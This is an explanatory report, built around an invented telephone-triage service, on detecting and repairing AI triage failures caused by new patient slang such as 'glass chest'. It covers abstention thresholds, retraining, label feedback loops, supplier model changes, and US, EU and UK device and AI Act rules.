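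The service can also use the calls to estimate how many patients the system under-triaged. If the nurse reaches 18 of the 22 and finds that 10 were urgent, the total is between 10 and 14, depending on the four she couldn't reach. If those four resemble the rest, it is about 12, which is the true number in this example. But a patient who doesn't answer may already be in hospital, so the service should check admissions and keep calling.

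### Containing the fault

If the outbreak stays the same size, each week brings 31 messages with the phrase. Twenty come from urgent patients, ten from patients whose symptoms aren't urgent, and about one from somebody with an ordinary cut. The service can limit the damage in four ways while it works on a repair:

| Choice | Cost per week | Extra urgent patients caught per week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
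| Send messages with the phrase to a nurse | 31 messages to read | Up to 12 | Patients wait until the nurse reads them |
| Rate them urgent by default | At most 10 unnecessary urgent reviews, plus one for the cut | 12 | Misses other wordings |
| Let the system abstain when text is unfamiliar | Depends on the threshold | Possibly none | The phrase looks familiar |
| Switch the system off | About 7,030 messages to read | Depends on the staff | A backlog for everyone |

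Rating the messages urgent is worthwhile because it leads to fewer than one unnecessary review for each emergency caught. Sending them to a nurse is better if she reads them within minutes, because she can ask what the patient means. At night, when a message might wait for hours, rating them urgent by default is safer. The service can also combine the two by rating every such message urgent and letting a nurse lower the rating once she has spoken to the patient.

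Switching the system off takes much more staff time. If a nurse needs three minutes per message, 31 messages take about an hour and a half, while 7,030 take about 350 hours, a week's work for more than nine full-time nurses. It may not be safer either, because the system still catches 638 of 720 urgent patients during the outbreak, and staff facing a long queue would have to catch more than 88.6% of them to do better. When Michigan paused its sepsis alert, clinicians could go on working much as they had before the alert, but a service that switches off its triage system is left with thousands of unsorted messages.

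Switching the system off makes sense when nobody can tell which patients the fault affects. If the software suddenly rates hardly anyone as urgent, for example, a list of phrases will not limit the problem.

### Why confidence is a poor trigger for abstention

A system that abstains gives no rating and passes the case to a person. Designers often make it abstain when its confidence is low. A sensible threshold reflects the unequal costs of under-triage and over-triage, which *CRS-Triage* (2026) points out. Let p̂ be the model's estimate of the probability that a patient is urgent, U the cost of under-triage, O the cost of over-triage and R the cost of a referral to a nurse. A non-urgent rating then has an expected cost of p̂U and an urgent one of (1 − p̂)O, so the system should refer the patient when

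$$R < \min\big(\hat{p}\,U,\ (1-\hat{p})\,O\big)$$

If U is 40, O is 4 and R is 1 in the invented service, the system refers every patient whose estimated risk is between 2.5% and 75%. When a message contains an unknown word and no other useful information, the model might fall back on the average risk of 10%. The system would then abstain, as it should, and send the patient to a nurse.

The same rule misses "glass chest" because it relies on the model's risk estimate, which is wrong here. If the model interprets the phrase as a small cut and estimates a risk of 2%, the expected loss from a non-urgent rating appears to be only 0.8, less than that of a referral. The true risk is two thirds, so the actual expected loss is about 27.

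Conformal prediction can still fail patients who use new symptom language, despite its statistical guarantee. It outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, for example, 90% of the time, and a system can abstain when the set has more than one answer. But the guarantee is an average over all patients and assumes that new patients resemble the ones the designer used to set the threshold. If the sets missed the right answer for all 30 extra "glass chest" patients, overall coverage would fall only from 90% to 89.6%.

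*CURA* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, the number of missed events per 1,000 patients whom a model handles without a clinician. This number rises only from 10 to about 12 for the invented service as a whole, but it is 400 per 1,000 among the 30 extra patients.

### How often medical LLMs abstain

Another problem is that LLMs seldom abstain. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, took multiple-choice medical questions, removed the correct answer and added the option "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question.

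*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions with and without an option to abstain. In some versions, another LLM had deleted details that a doctor would need. Offering the option raised models' uncertainty and willingness to abstain more than deleting the details did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning hardly helped, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their "thinking" mode on.

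Human raters then checked a small set of the questions with missing details. They thought abstaining was right in 77.55% of cases, but the model abstained in only 13.16% of those cases. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, where 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on 5 of those 38. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, because 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. However, abstaining on questions chosen at random would have been appropriate about 78% of the time, so the model did no better than chance. It apparently abstained only seven times, which is too few to judge reliably how well it chose when to abstain.

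Exam questions may encourage models to guess, but a triage system can also ask the patient for more information. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (October 2026) gave three models 50 synthetic cases, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. When given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%.

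Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's results under these three options with its results under a simple choice between deciding and abstaining. Of 32 wrong diagnoses under the simple choice, 14 became correct or went to a clinician under the three options. But Qwen also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses, and its overall rate of wrong diagnoses changed by only one percentage point, so it must have made about as many new mistakes as it avoided. In triage, some of that loss would be tolerable, since a needless referral takes a nurse a few minutes. Qwen's questions weren't very useful either. In the 81 cases where its question differed from a random one, its question led to a better result 16 times and a worse one 16 times.

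None of these studies tested new slang, and all three measured answers to medical questions or diagnoses, not urgency. Still, they give a hospital little reason to expect an LLM to notice on its own when it has misunderstood a patient. Testoni and Calixto (2026) add in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of a model's uncertainty varies with the specialty and the type of question, so a threshold that works for skin complaints may fail for breathing trouble. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave patients from unfamiliar settings the same confidence scores as textbook cases.

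Checks outside the model are a better trigger for referral than the model's own confidence. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) suggests that a system should at least warn its users or stop when it meets something unexpected. The software can detect a new word by checking its own vocabulary. To catch an old word with a new meaning, it needs a list of phrases that monitoring has flagged, and it should refer any message that contains one, however confident the model is.

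### What staff do when a system abstains

Abstention helps patients only if the person who takes over makes a good decision. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 259 hospital clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure. On the questions that an AI got wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong prediction. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of the prediction. Their accuracy was between these two figures, but they were more likely than clinicians without AI to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated.

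The experiment used written cases and withheld every wrong AI prediction, which no real system can do. Jabbour and colleagues found the rise in missed treatment mainly among clinicians who hadn't used AI in their practice before. Perhaps some of them took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A triage nurse might do the same with an unrated message, so the screen should show her the reason for the referral, such as "may mean chest tightness with low oxygen, ask about breathing".

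Abstaining can itself be a mistake when no clinician takes over. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician classed a model's hedged reply to an emergency as a deferral and judged it inappropriate because the patient needed a definite instruction to seek urgent care.

### Five repairs

Containment deals with one phrase. A repair should also handle the other ways in which patients describe the same illness, without spoiling the ratings of people with real cuts. The times in this table are rough estimates:

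| Repair | Time needed | Data needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Hours | A confirmed meaning | Misses variants and catches real cuts |
| Glossary for an LLM | Hours to a day | A definition and a few examples | The model ignores the entry or applies it too widely |
| Search access for an LLM | Days | Published pages that explain the phrase | Finds the old meaning, or the model doesn't search |
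| Recalibration | Weeks | Recent patients with known outcomes | Moves whole groups of patients together |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Many labelled messages with the new meaning | Old data drown the new, or the labels are wrong |

A person can write a rule quickly because doing so requires no data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that after a sudden change, such as a drug safety alert, staff can edit a rule-based system by hand, but a learned system has no earlier data that reflect the change.

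A glossary works in a similar way for an LLM. The service adds a line to the model's instructions, such as "Some patients now use 'glass chest' to mean a tight chest. Ask about breathing unless the patient mentions an injury." The Korean benchmarks suggest that this will help, though perhaps less with a phrase like "glass chest", whose words the model already knows. However, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, cites work in which some medical models got worse after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

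Letting the model search requires no glossary but helps little early in an outbreak. To address this, the service's own clinicians can maintain a short file of notices for the model to search.

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts the probabilities it produces. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Recalibration is often enough. Guan and colleagues describe one comparison of five updating strategies in which simple recalibration frequently did as well as more complex methods. But it can't fix "glass chest". As long as b is positive, recalibration leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so those ranked too low stay there. The outbreak also raises the urgent share only from 10.0% to 10.2%, and an adjustment of that size would move a patient from a 2% risk to about 2.1%.

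The service could recalibrate only its predictions for wound complaints, where the urgent share has risen from 20 in 350 (5.7%) to 40 in 380 (10.5%). That would nearly double the predicted risk for hundreds of people with ordinary cuts, and the predictions for "glass chest" patients would still be far too low.

### A model for COVID-19 messages, built with 573 labels

Retraining is the most thorough repair, and an example from the early pandemic shows how to do it with few labels. *Identifying the Perceived Severity of Patient-Generated Telemedical Queries Regarding COVID* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2022) used messages that people sent to three online medical services between 7 February and 25 March 2020. Three of the researchers labelled each of 573 messages as severe or not, and the majority vote set the final label.

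Their best model was Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that turns a whole message into one embedding. For each training message A, the researchers picked a random message P with the same label and a random message N with the other label, then trained the model to reduce

$$\max\big(0,\ d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha\big)$$

The distance between two embeddings is d. The loss is 0 when N is at least α farther from A than P is. The researchers drew ten such triples for each of about 458 training messages, which gave 4,580 examples. To rate a new message, the program used the labels of that message's ten nearest neighbours.

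Sentence-BERT scored 0.917 on F1, which combines precision and recall, against 0.865 for a model based on word counts. Over the whole dataset, it made 47 errors and the word-count model made 77. A version of BERT with further training on clinical notes did no better than ordinary BERT, probably because clinicians don't write as patients do. Negation caused errors, as when a patient listed the symptoms he did not have. The model also missed a case where a patient wrote that he had all the symptoms of coronavirus except a high fever, because he didn't name the symptoms he had.

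A few hundred labels can adapt a language model to a new subject, but they may not teach it to recognise urgency, because "severe" in this study usually meant any active symptom, including a runny nose or a sore throat. The labellers weren't clinicians, and the researchers tested the model on random fifths of the data rather than on later messages. At 30 messages a week, the invented service would need about 19 weeks to collect 573 examples.

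### New cases among old ones

A service that retrains earlier has to mix a few new cases with many old ones. The past year's records contain about 52 uses of "glass chest". If one in ten was urgent, that makes about 5. The first two weeks of the outbreak add 36 uses, 24 of them urgent. A model that judged the phrase by itself would learn a risk of

$$\frac{5+24}{52+36} \approx 33\%$$

which is half the true figure. The 36 messages are also only 0.01% of a year's text, so a model can ignore them almost without raising its average error. Something like this may explain why retraining at the Perth hospital left Williams and colleagues with models that missed about as many admissions as before.

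The developer can count each new message ten times, which raises the learned risk to about 59%. But the model may then learn accidental details of 36 people, such as the name of the town where most of them live. Training only on recent messages causes catastrophic forgetting, where the model loses what it had learned about older or rarer conditions. Guan and colleagues cite a simulation on hospital records in which repeated updates increased false alarms even though the AUROC looked stable, and retraining on the full history worked better than updating on recent data alone. When a term takes on a new meaning, it seems best to keep the full history but remove or relabel the old uses that would mislead the model.

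*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) notes that a team can't correct some shifts until it has enough data from the new conditions. Until then, the team has to rely on a rule.

### Ratings that turn into labels

Retraining relies on the labels being correct, but the old system helped produce them. If that system rated a patient's urgency too low and the patient went home without tests, the missed emergency is labeled "non-urgent" in the next model's training data.

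If the service learns about only half of the emergencies it misses, its records show 14 urgent patients among the 30 in the second week (8 caught and 6 discovered later) instead of 20. The new model is then trained on data with an urgent share of 47% when the true share is 67%. It will probably also rate some future patients' urgency too low, and those mistakes will enter the records used to train the next version.

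Good care can also distort the labels. If staff act on an urgent rating and prevent a collapse, the record shows a high predicted risk and no collapse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains how this makes a model appear to overestimate risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated clinicians treating more of the patients whom a model flagged, often successfully. The measured AUROC fell substantially, although the model was as good as before. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that an update based on such data can remove useful signals.

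Measured accuracy can therefore be a misleading guide to whether a model helps or harms patients. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can harm patients while its accuracy holds up, and a fall in its ability to separate high from low risk can be a sign that it is helping. The problem can also arise in practice. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that when a team built a new version of Scotland's score for the risk of emergency admission, general practitioners could already see the old version's scores and might have acted on them.

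A triage service can reduce both distortions by using labels that don't depend on what happened after the rating. Clinicians can review patients, including a random sample of those the system rated non-urgent, and judge how urgent each one was at first contact, regardless of the outcome. The service should also store the rating staff saw and what they did in response. Automatic retraining on the previous day's outcomes leaves no time for these checks.

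### Retesting and recording

The repaired system needs three sets of test messages. One uses "glass chest" in the new sense, another describes real cuts, and the third covers a broad range of ordinary emergencies to check whether the repair has damaged anything else. The developer can't reuse messages from the glossary or the training data. Even if the system catches all 20 urgent patients in the first set, its true miss rate could still be 14%.

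Testing on stored messages isn't enough to decide whether the repaired system should go live. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a framework for running models inside a hospital's record system, reports a silent test of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on new patients than on past records, partly because some data weren't available in time. The paper recommends basing the decision to go live on a silent trial. The triage service should keep its temporary rule running throughout the trial and remove it only if the repaired system does as well without it.

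The service then records the evidence for the change, the patients it contacted, the containment measures it chose, the old and new software versions, the test results and the person who approved the release. Regulation may limit which updates the service can make without a new review, as the next section explains.

### Too many alarms, and who can stop the system

A service that tries to respond to every alarm will soon start ignoring them. If an alarm goes off whenever a phrase reaches six uses in a week, chance alone produces about 620 false alarms a year. If patients give four phrases a dangerous new meaning in that time, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. The service should therefore have one or two trained people review a ranked list of alarms each day, instead of sending the raw alarms to its triage nurses. It should also count how many alarms lead to a change, and adjust the threshold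 if almost none do.

Temporary rules cause similar fatigue. If the service adds one a month and each produces 10 unnecessary urgent reviews a week, after a year staff will have 120 of them a week on top of about 700 real emergencies. Every rule should have an expiry date, after which someone has to justify keeping it.

Davis and colleagues recommend a team of clinicians, data scientists and health IT staff to maintain clinical models, and they list disabling a model among the team's options. A team is good at choosing a repair but may be slow to stop a dangerous system outside working hours. One named clinician, with a deputy, should therefore be able to suspend the system at any hour without asking the supplier or the finance department, though restarting it can require a second person's approval. The service should agree beforehand on the conditions that justify suspension and on how staff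 will handle the extra messages.

### When the supplier changes the model

When a hospital rents an LLM, the supplier may change the model without notice. Monitoring patients' messages won't detect this, because the patients and their words are the same. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The evidence and the model are both old, and ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of the changes.

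To separate the two effects, the service can send the same 300 messages to the model every night. If about 5% of the ratings normally differ from the usual answer, that makes 15 a night, with a standard deviation of about 4. A night with more than 26 differences therefore suggests that something has changed at the supplier's end. The set should include plenty of emergencies, because a change that affects only those would otherwise be hard to detect.

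The service should also ask for a fixed, dated version of the model and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. It needs to rerun all its tests on any new version, including those for old repairs, because a glossary that worked with one model may have no effect on the next. If the nightly check shows a large, unannounced change, the named clinician has a much stronger case for suspending the system than in the "glass chest" outbreak, because the change could affect any of the week's 7,000 patients and staff can't find those affected by searching for a phrase.

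## What regulators require of monitoring and updates

The invented triage service can start sending "glass chest" messages to a nurse within hours of an alarm. Changing the software can take longer, because triage software often counts as a medical device and its maker needs regulators' permission for some changes. Regulators also decide who has to watch for problems and how soon they have to report them.

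### When triage software is a device in the United States

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance reissued on 29 January, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but makers can learn from it what the agency intends to enforce. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

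1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations and doesn't direct or replace her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

A tool that rates written complaints for a nurse meets the FDA's first two criteria. It can also use a single oxygen reading and still meet them, but in an example from Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, hourly readings count as a pattern, so a tool that uses them fails the first criterion. The third criterion is harder to meet because a single urgency level may count as a specific directive. The FDA says it won't enforce its requirements for that reason if only one option is clinically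 appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Emergency triage software fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation, and that people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, confirmed in the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency now considers it under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed.

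In its examples, the FDA applies device rules more strictly to software for urgent conditions. It doesn't intend to enforce them on software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, but it does for acute back pain after an injury. It makes the same distinction between software that predicts future heart problems and software that predicts one in the next 24 hours. Software that alerts staff to sepsis is a device, and so is an algorithm that decides whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. A keyword list that flags emergencies would probably be one too, since the criteria depend on what the software is for and don't require it to use AI.

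The FDA's position is less clear on software that sorts a doctor's inbox, where messages may wait two or three days. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". A maker could argue that the doctor has time to read every message, but the software ranks messages to find patients who can't wait.

### Tools for patients

The exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, but it doesn't enforce the rules on all such software. Under a separate policy on device software, it has long chosen not to enforce them on symptom questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility.

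An emergency tool that a nurse supervises can therefore face a full review, while a questionnaire for patients at home may face none. The FDA bases this policy on the view that such questionnaires are low risk. That judgment is hard to accept for under-triage, because a patient at home has nobody to correct a wrong rating.

### What a change control plan allows

A device maker generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get some changes authorised in advance. The maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans.

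StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The first describes the changes. The second is a protocol for making them, including how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The third assesses the benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review if they would have needed it without a plan.

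Suppose the maker of the invented service's model wants to add the new meaning of "glass chest". Whether it can do so alone depends on what it wrote in the plan, perhaps a year before anyone used the phrase that way. The outcomes below are an interpretation of the guidance, not FDA decisions:

| What the plan covers | Can the maker add "glass chest"? |
|---|---|
| New expressions for symptoms the model already handles, once clinicians confirm the meaning | Yes, if the model passes the tests in the protocol |
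| Retraining every quarter on new records | Yes, at the next quarter, but a few dozen messages among a year's records may not fix the fault |
| Recalibration only | No |
| New expressions, but the repair also needs continuous oxygen readings from patients' homes | No, because the readings are a new kind of input |

The first plan is the most useful, but the FDA might find it too vague, because a plan has to describe changes specifically enough for the maker to test them. The maker could narrow it by naming the complaint categories, requiring two clinicians to confirm each meaning, and adding messages about real cuts to the tests.

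The tests also determine how long the repair takes. If the protocol requires 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 10% of urgent patients who use the new expression, the maker needs 29 urgent messages without a miss. The outbreak produces 20 a week, so this takes about a week and a half. If the limit is 1%, the maker needs about 300 messages, which takes 15 weeks. A maker that promises a very strict test to get its plan authorised may be unable to repair the model quickly.

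Without a suitable plan, the maker would probably need a new submission. The FDA aims to decide on the most common kind, a 510(k), within 90 days, not counting time it spends waiting for the maker's answers. At 12 misses a week, the model would rate about 150 urgent patients too low in those 90 days if the service did nothing else.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes generally allows a maker to restore a device to its authorised specification without a new 510(k). A maker could argue that updating a triage model for new symptom language does only that, but the argument looks weak because the model still works exactly as it did when the FDA authorised it, and only the patients' language has changed.

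### Reporting harm in the United States

American monitoring rules focus on harm. The maker must investigate complaints. It must also report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

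Makers have no general duty to track changes in what patients write. The FDA can order surveillance of some devices, and a maker can commit to monitoring in its change control plan. The guidance on decision support recommends that exempt software warn the professional about missing or unexpected inputs. Such a warning could catch a new word like "unalive", but it would probably miss "glass chest" because both words are familiar.

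Reporting deadlines don't help until someone notices the fault, because the 30 days begin only when someone connects the 12 under-triaged "glass chest" patients with the software.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so it has to be assessed by a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to certify products. The maker has to collect and analyse data on the device's performance and safety throughout its life. It also has to set indicators and thresholds in advance. If there is a statistically significant rise in incidents that aren't serious on their own, the maker has to report it if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk.

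This is more active than waiting for complaints, but the regulation doesn't specifically require makers to track input shift. A maker could choose overall sensitivity as its indicator, which the "glass chest" outbreak would barely affect.

The maker must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and within 2 days for a serious threat to public health. An incident counts as serious if it might have led to death or serious harm, so under-triaging the "glass chest" patients could count even if a nurse reached all of them in time.

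The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage (listed in Annex III) and AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main requirements for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028.

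Triage software can belong to both groups. The law firm CMS lists medical devices under the later date, but the new regulation specifies only that systems in both groups follow the approval procedure for medical devices. The recital that explains the dates doesn't specify which date applies to these systems, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier date, December 2027.

Once the duties apply, the maker needs a plan for monitoring the system in use. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first date. The hospital must also monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, and suspend its use and tell the maker if the system appears to pose a risk. It must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This comes closest to a duty to track input shift, but a hospital controls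 its message form and not the words patients type into it.

Injuries from AI medical devices will still be reported through the medical device system. For these devices, incident reports under the AI Act will cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

The AI Act has something like the American plan for updates. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the maker set out in the first assessment don't require a new assessment. But a significant change to a certified medical device generally still needs the notified body's approval.

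The amended act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. A triage company could use this agreement to require notice before the supplier changes the LLM.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has applied new monitoring rules since 16 June 2025. Like the European rules, they require manufacturers to have a monitoring plan, look for trends, and report serious incidents within 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on severity. Neither set of rules specifically requires manufacturers to track input shift. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

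Approval in Britain can be less strict than in the EU because Britain's older classification rules have put much standalone software in the lowest class, which makers certify themselves. Makers can also approve their own fixes to these tools. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published non-binding joint principles for change control plans.

The National Health Service in England adds two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and a log of hazards with the steps taken to control them. They apply even to health software that isn't a medical device. A hospital could enter "patients use a familiar phrase with a new, dangerous meaning" as a hazard before launch and list phrase counting as a control. The standards require staff to reassess the risks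 after a change, but don't require them to look for unfamiliar language.

| Rules | Who must monitor | Is tracking input shift compulsory? | Deadline for a serious incident | Who approves a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Maker; hospitals report harm | No general duty | Maker 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent; hospital 10 working days | Maker if minor or in an authorised plan, otherwise FDA |
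| EU Medical Device Regulation | Maker | Not specifically; performance and trends are | 15, 10 or 2 days | Maker if minor, otherwise notified body |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Maker and hospital | Partly, where the hospital controls the inputs | Injuries from devices follow the row above | Maker if set out in the first assessment, otherwise notified body |
| MHRA rules, Great Britain | Maker | Not specifically; performance and trends are | 15, 10 or 2 days | Maker in the lowest class, otherwise often an approved body |
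| NHS England standards | Maker and health organisation | Only if they list it as a control | No fixed number of days | Maker and organisation, each with a clinical safety officer |

### Chatbots whose makers say they don't diagnose

Monitoring and update requirements depend largely on a product's intended use, which its maker can influence by how it describes the product. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

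In the United States, such a statement helps the maker but doesn't settle whether the FDA oversees the software. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that labelling, claims or functions that suggest clinical decisions or time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. A chatbot that tells someone with asthma whether to go to an emergency department is giving a patient a recommendation, which seems to fit the FDA's description of a device. But the 2026 guidance has no test for general chatbots, and the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules on products it considers low-risk.

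In the EU, the maker's instructions, advertising and other statements largely define a product's intended purpose. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical use or emergency triage would usually fall outside the medical device rules and the AI Act's high-risk duties. The amended act gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising chatbots built by the company that made the underlying model, with exceptions that include medical devices. The UK's MHRA similarly wrote in 2023 that general-purpose LLMs without medical claims were unlikely to be medical devices.

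A disclaimer can also shift work to hospitals. If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a high-risk triage tool, the AI Act treats the hospital as the provider and gives it the maker's duties. The original company then has to share documentation, known limitations and failure modes. But the amended act removes this obligation if the company clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which would leave the hospital responsible for a model it can't inspect.

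If a chatbot falls outside the device rules, nobody has a device maker's duty to look for missed emergencies. The company that runs it is best placed to look for them because it may hold the conversations.

### Approval and delay

The case for strict approval is that a quick fix can cause new harm. In Hua and colleagues' tests, a short instruction improved a model's accuracy but made it miss more urgent cases. An outside reviewer can require separate results for emergencies and tests that include real cuts as well as the new phrase "glass chest".

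The argument against requiring regulators to review an update before release is that patients remain exposed to a known fault during the review. Approval also gives limited protection against new language, since the regulator would have authorised the original model before anyone used "glass chest" in the new sense.

The delay matters less if someone can protect patients in the meantime. If the hypothetical service sends every "glass chest" message to a nurse during a 90-day review, she reads about 400 messages, or roughly 20 hours of work at three minutes each. That is little work in return for an independent check, and changing who reads a message usually doesn't change the device. Strict approval is therefore reasonable for a permanent repair, as long as the service can start sending messages to a nurse without waiting for approval.

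If a patient-facing tool has no nurse to take over when it fails, only the maker can contain the fault. It would make sense for regulators to authorise a narrow emergency change to such tools in advance, such as a rule that can only raise a patient's urgency or tell them to speak to a clinician. The maker could apply it at once with an expiry date, report it, and submit the full repair for review.

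The AI Act's transition rules could discourage repairs. A system already on the market when the high-risk requirements begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, in which case it must meet all of them, including a new assessment. If retraining a triage model to recognise "glass chest" counts as a significant change, the maker can avoid these requirements by leaving the fault in place.
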